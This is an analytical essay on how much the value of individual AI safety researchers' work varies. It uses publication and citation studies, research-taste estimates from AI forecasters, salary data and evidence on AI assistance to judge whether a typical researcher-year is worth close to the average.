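A forecaster might fit a power law to past research output to predict the value of an average new safety researcher. If the exponent is close to 2, the prediction depends mainly on the largest contribution the forecaster believes one person could make. The records of ordinary researchers contain little evidence about that maximum.

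### Two meanings of "typical researcher"

A funder who asks what a typical researcher-year is worth may be thinking of the median researcher. In the invented field, a year of the median researcher's work is worth 0.44 in a million if the top tenth of researchers produce half the output.

The funder may instead mean somebody about whom they know nothing. The expected value of that person's year is the mean, one in a million, as it is for the student who cannot yet judge their own ability. Half of it comes from the 10% chance that the person is in the top tenth (0.1 × 5 = 0.5), and the other half from the 90% chance that they are not (0.9 × 0.56 ≈ 0.5).

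The average researcher is worth 2.3 times as much as the median researcher. In expectation, 100 researchers drawn at random are worth 100 average researchers, but 100 median researchers would be worth 44 average ones.

Even vague evidence about a person changes the figure substantially. Someone who learns only that they are not in the top tenth should lower their expected value from 1 in a million to 0.56 in a million. Someone who learns only that they are in the more productive half should raise it to 1.8 in a million, because that half produces 90 per cent of the output. These figures don't show how reliably anyone can learn this in advance. Daniel pointed out in the forum discussion that a lottery could do better than a method that judges most candidates well but is biased towards ordinary ones, because the expected output of someone chosen by lottery is the mean.

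### How noisy the average of a small group is

A randomly chosen researcher is worth the mean only in expectation, and the average of a small group can be far from it. For a log-normal distribution, the standard deviation of output divided by the mean is √(e^(σ²) − 1), which is 2.04 when σ = 1.28. The standard error of a group's average, which measures how far it is likely to be from the true mean, is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people. It is about 65 per cent of the mean for ten people, 20 per cent for 100 and 6 per cent for 1,000.

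With σ = 0.84, the standard error of the average output of 100 people is about 10 per cent, compared with about 3 per cent for 100 cooks. The average output of 100 researchers from the more unequal field is as uncertain as that of two or three cooks.

Most of the noise in a group's average comes from whether the group includes one of the very best people. In the field where the top tenth produce half the output, the top 1 per cent produce 15 per cent. A random group of 100 has a 37 per cent chance of including none of them, and such groups have an average output about 14 per cent below the true mean. A small group's average is therefore below the true mean more often than above it, but is occasionally well above it. The median is not much steadier, with a standard error of about 16 per cent for 100 people.

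If output follows a power law with an exponent of 3 or less, its standard deviation is infinite, as Newman shows. That range includes 2.43, the exponent at which the top tenth of researchers produce half of the output. The usual formula for the standard error then does not apply, and averages settle down more slowly than usual as the group grows.

This limits what anyone can learn by comparing the output of two cohorts. Suppose each cohort has 50 people, drawn at random from the log-normal field with σ = 1.28. The standard error of each cohort's average is 29 per cent of the field's mean, and the standard error of the difference between the two averages is 41 per cent. One cohort could easily appear 40 per cent more productive than the other by chance, and a real advantage of 20 per cent would usually go undetected.

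## How much of the difference belongs to the person

80,000 Hours uses a lottery to explain why past output can mislead anyone choosing among people, since winnings are very unequal even though every ticket was worth the same before the draw. Suppose the invented field of 1,000 researchers worked this way. The top tenth would still produce half of the output every year, but it would be a different tenth each time. The median researcher's year would still turn out to be worth 0.44 in a million. Before the year began, though, the expected value of anyone's work would be one in a million, so a funder would have no reason to prefer one researcher to another.

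Realised output is what a person produced. Predicted output is what a well-informed observer could have expected beforehand, and it is all a funder has to go on. If luck plays any part, realised output is more unequal across people than predicted output.

A predictable difference in output between two researchers may come from their jobs rather than from the researchers themselves. A professor with twenty assistants will almost certainly publish more next year than a professor with none, but if the two swapped jobs, part of the advantage would go to the one who gained the assistants.

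### Ability as a product of many factors

In 1957 the physicist William Shockley reported that the most prolific people in research laboratories published up to a hundred times as much as the least prolific. According to *The fair reward problem* (Sornette, Wheatley and Cauwels, 2019), this surprised him because heart rates, running speeds and exam results seldom vary by more than a factor of two or three.

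Shockley argued that publishing a paper takes several abilities, whose effects multiply. He listed eight: thinking of a good problem, working on it, recognising a worthwhile result, deciding when to stop and write up, writing adequately, profiting from criticism, submitting to a journal, and persisting with the changes it asks for. Someone 50 per cent better than a colleague at all eight would publish about 26 times as much (1.5⁸). The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and a sum of many independent parts tends towards a bell curve, so the model leads to a log-normal distribution. Shockley's laboratory data had roughly that shape.

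Zener (1970) added an upper limit to each factor, since nobody can, for example, do better than always recognising a worthwhile result. He found that this version agreed with Shockley's data, Lotka's data, and the publication rates of 1,539 American clinical chemists, which neither a power law nor a log-normal distribution fitted. He needed more factors for more varied groups.

Modest differences in ability can produce a heavy tail only if there are many factors or if the factors are correlated. In AGB's simulation, two independent factors with the spread of IQ scores gave the top 1 per cent just 1.6 per cent of the output. Eight such factors would give a σ of 0.42, and it would take about 73 to reach 1.28. But people who are good at one part of research are often good at others. If each pair of the eight factors had a correlation of 0.5, σ would be 0.9, and the top fifth would produce about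 half of the output.

Ability could therefore explain the measured inequality, but the model doesn't establish that it does, because the same arithmetic works if some of the factors are a good supervisor, an expensive microscope or luck.

### A stable personal factor and luck

In *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, Sinatra, Wang and colleagues tried to separate the researcher's contribution from luck. They studied the 2,887 long-career physicists whose records Daniel and Todd's estimates are based on, and measured each paper by the citations it received in its first ten years.

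Sinatra and colleagues first looked at when in a career a scientist's most-cited paper appears, and found that it is equally likely to be any paper in the sequence. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for his first paper, while John Fenn did his prize-winning work late in life, after Yale had forced him to retire. When Sinatra and colleagues shuffled the citation counts among each person's papers, the shuffled careers looked the same as the real ones. Most people publish their most-cited paper in the first 20 years, but the shuffled careers showed this too, so the pattern comes from when people write the most papers.

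The simplest explanation would be that citations are pure luck and that some people just have more attempts. Sinatra and colleagues tested this by drawing the citations of every paper from one distribution that all scientists shared. The result did not match the real careers. The best papers of prolific scientists had more citations than the model gave them, and people with one very highly cited paper tended to have well-cited papers throughout their careers. They therefore added a number for each scientist:

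c = Q × p

Here c is the paper's citations after ten years, and p is the project's potential, which is drawn at random from the same distribution for everyone. Q is the scientist's own multiplier, which stays the same for the whole career. Three physicists who had each written about 100 papers had Q values of 10, 3.3 and 1.5.

Both Q (the scientist's part) and p (luck) are roughly log-normal. Among the physicists, the logarithm of p has a variance of 0.93 and the logarithm of Q has a variance of 0.21. Luck therefore accounts for 82 per cent of the variance in the logarithm of a single paper's citations and the scientist for 18 per cent, so one successful paper is weak evidence about its author.

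Over a career the luck of individual papers mostly averages out. The logarithm of the number of papers has a variance of 0.33, and its covariance with the logarithm of Q is 0.09, because people with a high Q also tend to write somewhat more. The luck that remains after a typical career of about 28 papers adds roughly 0.06. The variance in the logarithm of career citations is then:

0.21 + 0.33 + 2 × 0.09 + 0.06 = 0.78

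This corresponds to a σ of 0.88, almost exactly the 0.87 implied by the physicists' top shares. Luck with individual papers makes up only about 8 per cent of it. The rest comes from Q and from the number of papers, which the model takes as given.

Q was also stable. Sinatra and colleagues took 823 physicists with at least 50 papers each and calculated Q separately from the first and second halves of each physicist's work. For 95 per cent of them, the two values differed by no more than chance would produce. Q distinguished the Nobel laureates better than total citations or the number of papers did.

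Q may not measure talent. Sinatra and colleagues do not know where it comes from, and they note that the equation would be the same if Q reflected someone's education, institution or research community. Wang said in Kellogg Insight's *Why a Scientist’s Big Break May Be Just Around the Corner* (2016) that a high Q does not necessarily make someone a better researcher, only better at turning a topic into a paper that attracts attention. The study's sample also leaves out everyone who quit research early.

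Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra (2019), in *Success and luck in creative careers*, applied the same equation to 28 kinds of creative work, including the papers of 1.2 million scientists. For each field they calculated the fraction of the variance in log impact that comes from luck. In every field, luck accounted for slightly more of the variance than the person did. The fraction was lowest in classical and hip-hop music, at 0.507. Among the sciences, theoretical computer science was near the bottom at 0.517 and astronomy was highest at 0.555.

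These values are far below the 0.82 for the long-career physicists, and the samples may explain part of the gap. The physicists all published in one family of journals and had careers that lasted 20 years, so their Q values probably differ less than those of scientists in general. Estimates of Q from short careers are also noisy, and luck in the estimates makes people look more different than they are. The person's contribution to a single paper is therefore between a fifth and a half, depending on who is compared.

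### Cumulative advantage

The sociologist Robert Merton proposed in 1968 that recognition goes disproportionately to scientists who already have it. He called this the Matthew effect, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew. It is part of a wider process called cumulative advantage, in which early success attracts resources that produce further success. Kwiek and Roszka (2026) describe one example in *Success in Science*, where articles in prestigious journals help scientists win grants, and the grants pay for the staff and equipment that produce more articles.

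Such a loop can make identical people very unequal. In a simple model, everyone in a field is equally able and starts with the same output. Each year a person's output rises or falls at random, typically by about 20 per cent, and the change carries over into the next year because people gain an assistant after a good year and lose one after a bad year. After 20 years, the σ of yearly output is about 0.8, and the top fifth of people produce nearly half of the total. Output is then about as unequal as among the Norwegian academics Kyvik studied.

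If people differed only in a fixed ability, yearly output would be equally unequal at every career age, whereas cumulative advantage would make inequality grow as a cohort gets older. In 1974, Paul Allison and John Stewart tested this with survey data on American university scientists and found that both recent publications and citations were more unequal among people who had been in science longer. But the survey compared people of different ages at one time, so some of the increase could reflect changes in the profession between generations.

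The physicists' records give cumulative advantage mixed support. Physicists with the most-cited best papers almost tripled their yearly number of papers over their careers, while the others increased theirs only modestly, so the gap in quantity widened. But citations per paper did not rise after a physicist's greatest success, which is when the Matthew effect should be strongest. Among these physicists, early success may have led to more papers, but it does not seem to have led to better-cited ones. An advantage that predates the first paper, such as a place in a famous doctoral programme, would not show up in this test because it would raise Q from the start.

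In *On the nature of human performance in competitive endeavors* (2026), Zhukov, Tsiamyrtzis and Pavlidis tried to infer the cause from the shape of the tail. They argued that cumulative advantage should produce a power law, and that skill accumulating over repeated fair contests should produce a log-normal distribution. If success is easy and one win hardly helps with the next, the tail should be thinner still. They fitted all three to the grant totals of 1,323 computer scientists funded by the US National Science Foundation and 524 biologists funded by the National Institutes of Health. The log-normal fitted best in both groups and the power law failed, though the thinner curve was also just acceptable for the computer scientists. This is evidence against the most extreme form of cumulative advantage, in which one or two people take nearly everything. It is little evidence about ability,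 since the imaginary field of identical people also ends up with a log-normal distribution.

### Position and staff

The best test of whether output depends on the person or the job is to follow people who change jobs. *Young Male and Female Scientists* (2023) describes a 2022 study by Sam Zhang and colleagues, who had publication data on 78,000 faculty in 25 disciplines at American universities. Zhang's team matched 778 mid-career researchers in pairs, in which one member moved to a university with more funded graduate students and postdocs and the other moved to one with fewer. They concluded that scientists at elite universities publish more because the extra labour gives them larger research groups, not because they are inherently more talented.

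Students and postdocs also work full time, so their time counts toward the researcher-years behind a professor's papers. A professor with nine staff and 20 papers a year has the same output per researcher-year as someone who writes two papers a year alone. Full counting, which gives every author full credit for each paper, would credit the professor with ten times as much.

Place seems to affect citations as well. *Foreign-trained faculty and the collaborative organization of high-impact U.S. science* (2026) found that faculty trained abroad published on average 1.13 more papers a year than those trained in the United States, and 0.09 more papers among the most-cited 1 per cent. Among people in the same institution, field, academic rank and year, the gap in total papers was still 0.89, but the gap in top papers disappeared. So where people worked accounted for the difference in top papers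 but only about a fifth of the difference in total papers. However, universities hire people partly for their top papers, so comparing colleagues within one university removes some real differences between people along with the effect of the place.

*Merit and placement in the American faculty hierarchy* finds that the rank of the department that hires an archaeologist is not clearly related to how much they publish early on, but is related to how much they publish over their career. Either better departments make people more productive, or hiring committees recognise promise that early publications do not reveal. The study leans against the idea that hiring is purely on merit, and notes that archaeologists rarely move mid-career.

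*The European research elite* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion from survey data on academics in 11 countries. Institutional factors were weak predictors of who was a top performer, which the study takes as support for the "sacred spark" theory that some scientists have a stronger inner drive whatever their surroundings. Zhang's design is stronger on this question because it follows the same people as they move, whereas a survey compares different people in different places. The two studies also measure different things, and a university's management and finances may matter little even if the number of postdocs matters a lot.

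### How well early output predicts later output

Kwiek and Szymula (2025), in *Quantifying lifetime productivity changes*, ran the largest study of whether the most productive scientists remain the most productive. They followed 320,564 scientists from 38 rich countries who had been publishing for at least 25 years and were still active in 2023. They ranked each person's output against others in the same discipline at three stages: years 5–14 after the first publication, years 15–24, and the most recent five years. They gave more weight to articles in prestigious journals.

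Of the 32,063 scientists in the top tenth in mid-career, 52 per cent had been in the top tenth in their early career, and 84 per cent had been in the top three tenths. Only 162, or 0.5 per cent, had risen from the bottom tenth. Similarly, 54 per cent of the late-career top tenth came from the mid-career top tenth. Between early and mid-career, 48 per cent of top computer scientists stayed in the top tenth, slightly below the average, compared with 58 per cent of top mathematicians.

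Smaller studies that Kwiek and Szymula describe found similar persistence. Among 497 French physicists, two-thirds of the most productive quarter stayed in that quarter between 1986 and 1997. Of 2,883 top-performing Italian scientists, 55 per cent were still top performers in the next four-year period, but only 35 per cent were top performers for three periods in a row.

If log output follows a bell curve at both stages, 52 per cent persistence implies a correlation of about 0.76 between early and middle career. Squaring this gives an r² of about 0.58, which is the fraction of the variance in later output that early output can predict.

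Persistence on this scale could come from stable ability, but it doesn't have to. In the imaginary field of identical people, output in year 10 and output in year 20 correlate at 0.71, because everyone carries their accumulated luck with them. About 47 per cent of those in the top tenth in year 20 would have been there in year 10, compared with the 52 per cent that Kwiek and Szymula measured between early and middle career. Late risers would be even rarer than in the real data, with about one in 3,000 of the top tenth having come from the bottom tenth. The rarity of late bloomers, which was the headline result, is therefore not evidence for fixed ability over lasting advantage.

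The cause of a scientist's lead may not matter for predicting their output. If the lead persists, a funder can rely on it whether it comes from talent or from a well-staffed laboratory, as long as the scientist keeps the laboratory. The cause matters more for a scientist about to change fields, whose laboratory and reputation may not carry over.

The study is also less informative about newcomers than about established scientists. It includes only people who stayed in research for 25 years, so it cannot be used to predict who will leave, and its early-career stage begins five years after the first publication and lasts for ten. Among computer scientists, being in the early-career top tenth multiplied the odds of being in the mid-career top tenth by about 15, after allowing for gender, citations, team size and international collaboration. But the regression had an R² of only 0.18, so much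 remained unknown even with the early-career record. Kwiek said in Times Higher Education's *Late blooming in STEM careers 'almost never happens'* (2026) that publication indicators work well for large numbers of people and much worse for individuals, and that nobody should give up research early because of them.

Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaule studied about 4,700 people who competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, between 1981 and 2000. Each additional point scored, out of a possible 42, was associated with about 2.6 per cent more mathematics papers and 4.5 per cent more citations in later life. This is good evidence that some of the difference belongs to the person, because a test taken before a career begins cannot reflect grants, staff or a university's reputation. 80,000 Hours counts the study among the clearest evidence that heavy-tailed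 output is partly predictable.

However, the effect is small compared with the inequality among scientists. Ten extra points predict about 29 per cent more papers, and the full range from 0 to 42 predicts a threefold difference. Competitors from poorer countries went on to produce about a third fewer papers than those from rich countries with the same score, so circumstances mattered too.

The physicists' data suggest how quickly a research record becomes informative. Suppose an observer knows only the citations of someone's first k papers and averages their logarithms. The average contains the person's Q plus luck with a variance of 0.93/k, and the fraction of the variance in log career citations that it can predict is:

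r² = (0.21 + 0.09)² ÷ ((0.21 + 0.93/k) × 0.78)

With one paper this gives 0.10, rising to 0.26 with four papers and 0.45 with 20. It cannot exceed 0.55 however many papers the observer has, because Q does not fully determine how many papers a person will write. The calculation is optimistic for newcomers because it uses citations from the ten years after each paper, which nobody has when the paper is new. Sinatra and colleagues tried a similar forecast with real careers, using each scientist's first 20 papers to predict their h-index, the largest number h such that h of their papers have at least h citations each. The forecast was within two standard deviations for 71 per cent of the scientists, compared with the roughly 95 per cent expected if the model's margin of error were right, so real careers are less predictable than the equation implies.

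### The spread of predicted output

These estimates of r² let us calculate how unequal researchers look in advance. We can split the logarithm of a person's output into a part that an observer can predict and an independent part that they cannot. If the logarithm has variance σ² and the predictable part accounts for a fraction r² of that variance, that part has variance r²σ² and standard deviation rσ.

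The unpredictable part still affects everyone's expected output, because a lucky surprise adds more than an unlucky one takes away. But it multiplies everyone's expected output by the same amount, e^((1 − r²)σ²/2), so it does not change how people compare. Predicted output is therefore log-normal with spread rσ, and:

mean ÷ median of predicted output = e^(r²σ²/2)

With σ = 1.28 and r² = 0.25, the spread of predicted output is 0.64 and its mean is only 1.23 times its median, compared with 2.27 times for realised output. The table shows how this affects the value of a researcher-year in the invented field, where the average value is one in a million and the top tenth produce half of the output.

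| Fraction of variance predicted (r²) | Spread of predicted output | Mean ÷ median | Median researcher's expected value (in a million) | Average expected value in the predicted top tenth (in a million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a lottery) | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 1.09 | 0.92 | 1.9 |
| 0.25 | 0.64 | 1.23 | 0.81 | 2.6 |
| 0.50 | 0.91 | 1.51 | 0.66 | 3.5 |
| 0.58 | 0.97 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 3.8 |
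| 1 (perfect foresight) | 1.28 | 2.27 | 0.44 | 5.0 |

When r² is 0.25, someone who looks typical is worth about 0.8 of the average, rather than 0.44, because they might turn out to be exceptional. The people who look best are worth less than their past output suggests, since some will prove less exceptional than they look. The predicted top tenth would produce 26 per cent of the output instead of half, so predicted output is about as unequal as the paper counts of the long-career physicists. 80,000 Hours similarly judges that predicted output in some fields, including science, is heavy-tailed, but less so than past records suggest.

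A value of 0.25 is reasonable for someone with a few papers. For an applicant who has done no research, a value nearer 0.1 seems more likely, and 0.5 or more is reasonable only after a decade of results. All three are rough, because they come from papers and citations in established sciences and depend on how well those measures track useful work.

The predictable part also includes the effects of a person's position. If half of it comes from the job, the staff and the institution, then with r² = 0.25 the person accounts for only an eighth of the variance in log output. The spread that would persist when people change jobs is then 0.45, and the mean is 1.11 times the median. A funder comparing candidates for the same post should therefore expect the typical one to be worth about 0.9 of the average.

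## Differences among AI and AI safety researchers

All the spreads used so far come from established sciences. For AI safety, nobody seems to have published a count of papers or citations per author. There are figures for computer science, a forecasting group's guesses about AI researchers, one experiment with 24 people, and news reports of salaries. Taken at face value, they give a σ from about 0.4 to 1.8. At the low end the median researcher is worth over 90 per cent of the average, and at the high end 20 per cent.

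### Papers and citations

Among the Polish computer scientists in Kwiek and Roszka's study, the top tenth wrote 45 per cent of the articles from 2016 to 2021. This implies a σ of about 1.16 and a median output of about half the mean. Li and colleagues found that the Gini coefficient of output in computer science then rose by about 11 per cent in four years, so σ is probably higher now.

Paper counts might well be even more unequal among safety researchers, for reasons unrelated to ability. The number of technical safety staff doubled between 2022 and 2025, so at least half of them are recent arrivals, and mixing short careers with long ones makes output look concentrated. Long author lists can also distort the counts. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, listed about 25 authors on its 2025 paper about the length of software tasks that AI can complete. Full counting credits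 each of them with a whole paper. In a field of 600 people, a few such papers could change who ranks as most productive.

Citation counts can also overstate a paper's contribution to safety. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues showed how to train an AI system on people's judgements of which of two behaviours is better. This was safety work, but AI companies later used the technique to make chatbots more helpful, and many of the paper's citations probably come from people who wanted a better product. Some critics think the technique sped up the race between AI companies. If they are right, the paper's citation count makes work that may have raised the risk look like a huge contribution.

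### Estimates of research taste

Forecasters of AI progress estimate how much researchers differ to predict how much faster research would go if AI systems matched the best people. They concentrate on research taste, the skill of choosing which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. *TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025) describes taste as a multiplier on computing power, since someone who picks the right experiment learns more from the same hardware.

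The most developed estimate is in the *AI Futures Model* (2025), a set of equations for how quickly AI companies could automate their own research. It comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*. In the model, research effort equals taste multiplied by the rate at which a company runs experiments, so a researcher with twice the taste gets twice as much out of the same experiments. Taste among human researchers follows a log-normal distribution, with a value of 1 at the median and 3.7 at the 99.9th percentile.

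The 99.9th percentile is 3.09 standard deviations above the middle, so:

σ = ln(3.7) ÷ 3.09 = 0.42

The mean is then only 9 per cent above the median. (Putting the top researcher at exactly three standard deviations gives a σ of 0.44 and a mean 10 per cent above the median.) The top tenth of researchers have 20 per cent of the total taste, whereas in the most unequal publication counts the top tenth produce half of the output.

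The 3.7 is a judgement based on little evidence. The project surveyed 12 people, and one of its members advised readers to take the answers with a "huge grain of salt". The answers are roughly consistent with a log-normal distribution, in which taste grows by the same factor per standard deviation between the 90th percentile and the top as between the median and the top. The ratio of the two growth rates was 1.01 if the top researcher is the best of 1,000 people and 0.95 if the best of 100. So the respondents did not think that the very best people have much better taste than a log-normal distribution predicts. Twelve people's impressions can't show that this is true, particularly if all of them have heard the same stories about brilliant colleagues.

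The project's estimate has moved upwards over time. *AI 2027* had used a ratio of about 3. After seeing early results from an experiment described below, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave their current figures. Lifland had raised his from 3.7 to 4, Kokotajlo's was already 4, and Halstead's was 4.35. The revisions hardly affect the average:

| Estimate | Top (99.9th percentile) ÷ median | σ | Mean ÷ median | Top tenth's share |
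|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | 3 | 0.36 | 1.07 | 18% |
| AI Futures Project, December 2025 | 3.7 | 0.42 | 1.09 | 20% |
| Lifland and Kokotajlo, August 2026 | 4 | 0.45 | 1.11 | 20% |
| Halstead, August 2026 | 4.35 | 0.48 | 1.12 | 21% |
| Physicists' personal multiplier Q | 4.1 | 0.46 | 1.11 | 21% |
| Field where the top tenth write half of the papers | 52 | 1.28 | 2.27 | 50% |

### Taste compared with total output

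The fifth row of the table is the closest thing to a check on the forecasters' guesses. It uses Q, a personal multiplier that Sinatra and colleagues calculated for each physicist. Q is similar to taste in the AI Futures Project's equations, because both multiply the result of each project and exclude the number of projects a person completes. The variance of Q implies that a physicist at the 99.9th percentile has 4.1 times the Q of the median physicist. That is within the range of the forecasters' guesses, though those were about a different field. The match could be a coincidence, and Q may not measure talent alone.

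The last row differs so much because publication counts also depend on luck, staff, position and hours worked. In the previous section, removing the unpredictable part, and then the half of the remainder attributed to the job, reduced σ from 1.28 to about 0.45. That half was an assumption, so the result does not confirm the taste estimates, but a σ of 1.28 for papers and 0.42 for taste can both be right.

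The taste figure probably understates how much the value of a safety researcher-year varies. It describes how much someone gets from a given set of experiments, but some people also finish more experiments, write them up better or persuade a company to use the result. Suppose the amount of work researchers complete varies as much as the long-career physicists' paper counts (σ = 0.57) and is unrelated to taste. The combined spread is then 0.71, and the median researcher is worth 0.78 of the average. The physicists' paper counts include their students' work, which tends to make this estimate of the spread too high.

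The taste figure also describes people an AI company has already hired, which narrows the range, while the safety field includes people fresh from an introductory course. The equations assume that everybody is working towards a goal the company can measure. A safety researcher can spend a year on a question whose answer turns out not to matter, or produce a test that wrongly reassures people. A log-normal distribution of taste cannot represent a year with zero or negative value.

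Taste in safety research is hard to measure because experts often disagree about what is good. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), at Anthropic, asked experienced safety researchers to judge research proposals for a benchmark called *TASTE*. The researchers initially agreed very little. After they discussed the proposals and revised their scores, the benchmark included 92 pairs, drawn from 50 proposals, chosen because the judges agreed on which was better. Even on these pairs, an experienced researcher would pick the agreed winner an estimated 77 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by guessing. One reader calculated that the judges spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, so haste may explain part of the disagreement. But admissions panels and grant committees often have little more time than that, so large differences in taste could exist without funders being able to detect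 them.

### An experiment with 24 experts

The experiment that influenced Lifland's estimate, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), is the only one that has directly tested AI researchers' taste under controlled conditions. It recruited 24 people who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each worked on one of eight open-ended problems in AI development, such as choosing training data for a small language model. They designed experiments and interpreted the results, while an AI coding agent wrote and ran all the code. Everyone had the same agent and a budget of 40 hours on one high-end chip, which removes most of the differences in staff and equipment that complicate publication counts.

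Jaffe and Sherburn mention "a large variance in human performance" but give no number for it. They mainly wanted to compare people with AI systems, so they used the best human attempt at each problem as the baseline. Even the full scores would be hard to turn into a σ for ability. The study had 24 people and eight problems, so on average three people worked on each problem and each person made one attempt. A good result might therefore reflect skill, a lucky first idea or a problem that suited that person. Measuring the spread properly would require each person to attempt several problems.

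The transcripts give some idea of what the better researchers did differently. The strongest first ran the same experiment several times to see how much the score varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Someone who skips this step may spend a large part of the budget building on a change that did nothing.

The size of a gap in the experiment also depends on how it is measured. The best human needed 2.3 times as much computing time as the best AI system, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same score, but the AI's final score was 14 per cent higher. Gaps between people would presumably also be smaller when measured by final score, because the last improvements to a score usually take the most computing time. Researchers who differ by a factor of 3.7 in their use of experiments may therefore differ by less in their results. If reductions in risk behave more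 like the final score than like computing time, the useful differences between safety researchers are smaller than the taste estimates suggest.

### What salaries can tell

In 2025 Meta tried to hire leading AI researchers from its rivals with pay offers unprecedented in science. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in June that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. That summer the *New York Times* reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, had accepted a package worth about $250 million over four years.

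Deitke's package was worth $62.5 million a year. Jaffe and Sherburn valued their experts' time at an average of $119 an hour, or about $240,000 for a researcher-year, so his package was about 260 times as large. If pay were proportional to output, and Deitke were the best researcher in a thousand, σ would be 1.8 and the mean would be five times the median, which is more unequal than any of the publication counts.

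Pay is appealing evidence because it reflects an employer's prediction of a researcher's output. Funders have to make the same kind of prediction, and the employer loses money if it is wrong. But pay also depends on the size of the company, because the same difference in ability is worth more to a larger one. Meta spent about $70 billion on data centres and other capital projects in 2025. A researcher who made that equipment 0.1 per cent more useful would be worth $70 million a year to Meta. The same improvement to a university's $1 million computer cluster would be worth $1,000.

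The pay of chief executives shows this effect. Xavier Gabaix and Augustin Landier estimated in 2008 that replacing the 250th-ranked chief executive in America with the best one would raise a company's value by only 0.016 per cent, although the best one earned several times as much. Competition for a few people at very large companies was enough to explain the gap in pay.

These offers also partly reflect things other than productivity. A researcher from a rival laboratory knows which of its experiments failed, and hiring one well-known person may attract others. The highest bidder is also likely to be the company that most overestimates the candidate. The publicised packages come from the extreme end of the market, and often consist largely of shares that the researcher receives only by staying.

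Salaries in safety organisations tend to understate differences between researchers. Non-profits and government institutes usually pay by grade, so two people in the same grade earn about the same even if one is far more useful. An AI company may pay a safety researcher more, but that reflects what the person could earn by improving its products. Nobody sells reductions in the risk of catastrophe, so there is no market price for comparing how much each researcher contributes to them.

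### How AI agents may change the gaps

Research involves both choosing what to do and doing it. AI agents that write code and run experiments help mostly with doing it, which could narrow or widen the differences in productivity between researchers.

In the example above, taste has a σ of 0.42 and the amount of work completed has a σ of 0.57, which together give 0.71. If agents do the work equally well for everyone, the differences in work completed disappear and σ falls to 0.42. The median researcher rises from 0.78 to 0.91 of the average. But people with good taste might also be better at directing many agents at once. If someone with twice the taste can also run twice as many useful projects, taste counts twice, so σ is 0.85 and the median falls to 0.70 of the average.

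Evidence that AI helps weaker workers most comes from routine jobs. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-support staff who received an AI assistant. Productivity rose by 15 per cent on average and by about 30 per cent among the less experienced, while the most experienced gained very little. The assistant was trained on the best workers' conversations and passed on their habits, but research has fewer right answers to pass on. The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026) reports gains of 14 to 26 per cent in customer support and software development, but weaker or even negative effects in tasks that need more judgement.

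Estimates disagree about how much AI helps people who build AI systems on average, let alone about who gains most. Lifland and colleagues cite a METR study in which AI made developers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, which METR considers too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff estimated a fourfold gain on average. People are poor judges of their own speed, and Anthropic's staff may be unusually good at using the company's tools.

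METR has since tried a better design for the purpose. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make the same program run faster, and METR randomly gave them either a recent AI model or an older one. Because everyone does the same task, a larger version could show whether the better model helps strong researchers more than weak ones. (A widely cited 2024 preprint claimed that AI mostly helped the best scientists in a materials laboratory, but MIT said in 2025 that it had no confidence in the data.)

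AI agents also increasingly do research. In July 2026, The Information reported that an OpenAI researcher considered GPT-5.6 better at AI research than most human interns. In Jaffe and Sherburn's experiment, Opus 5.5 beat the best human attempts at an average cost of $282 per run, compared with $9,123 for a person.

In that experiment, though, people had chosen the problems and a way to measure success before the AI systems started. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of their problems, the two AI models they tested were about half as efficient, although with four problems this could be chance. They did not test the ability to choose a problem. On the safety proposals in *TASTE*, the best AI model picked the agreed winner 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for experienced researchers. Humans' advantage is therefore mainly in deciding what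 to work on and how to tell whether it succeeded, and these are probably the skills in which safety researchers differ most.

That advantage may not last. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) kept only the runs of their model in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026, a figure based on their interpretation of a METR estimate. In the median run, AI's research taste already matched that of a median human researcher in September.

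An AI with median taste would make researchers look more equal if those in the lower half followed its suggestions. Suppose taste has a σ of 0.42. The lower half's effective taste would rise to the median of 1, the average would rise from 1.09 to 1.23, and the top tenth's share of the total would fall from 20 to 17 per cent. But the AI would have made the same suggestions without the people in the lower half, so on this measure they add nothing. The top tenth contribute half of what people add beyond the AI.

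So even the modest spread in the taste estimates can make the value of adding a researcher as unequal as the most unequal publication counts. The calculation assumes that a person's judgement and the AI's cannot improve each other, and it leaves out everything people contribute besides taste. If mediocre researchers often notice what the AI has missed, those in the lower half still add something. If AI taste rises to the 90th percentile of human researchers and the assumption holds, nine in ten of them add nothing through their choice of experiments.

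## How individual contributions combine into lower risk

So far, we have valued a researcher-year by assuming that a person's share of the risk reduction equals their share of the output. But the same unequal set of results from a thousand researchers could lower the risk through a single discovery, or fail to lower it because one necessary piece of work was missing. Valuing an ordinary researcher-year therefore requires choosing a rule for combining different people's contributions.

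### Contributions that add up

Under the simplest rule, contributions add up. If the n researchers in a field have outputs x₁, x₂ and so on up to xₙ, the reduction in the probability of catastrophe is:

R = c × (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ)

Here c converts a unit of output into risk reduction. The invented field of 1,000 researchers, whose top tenth produce half of the output (σ = 1.28), has followed this rule from the start. In *The O-Ring Sector and the Foolproof Sector*, the economist Garett Jones describes "foolproof" jobs of this sort, in which two mediocre workers provide the same effective labour as one excellent worker. Doubling the field doubles the risk reduction, as long as the newcomers resemble the existing researchers and find equally good problems.

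### Only the best result counts

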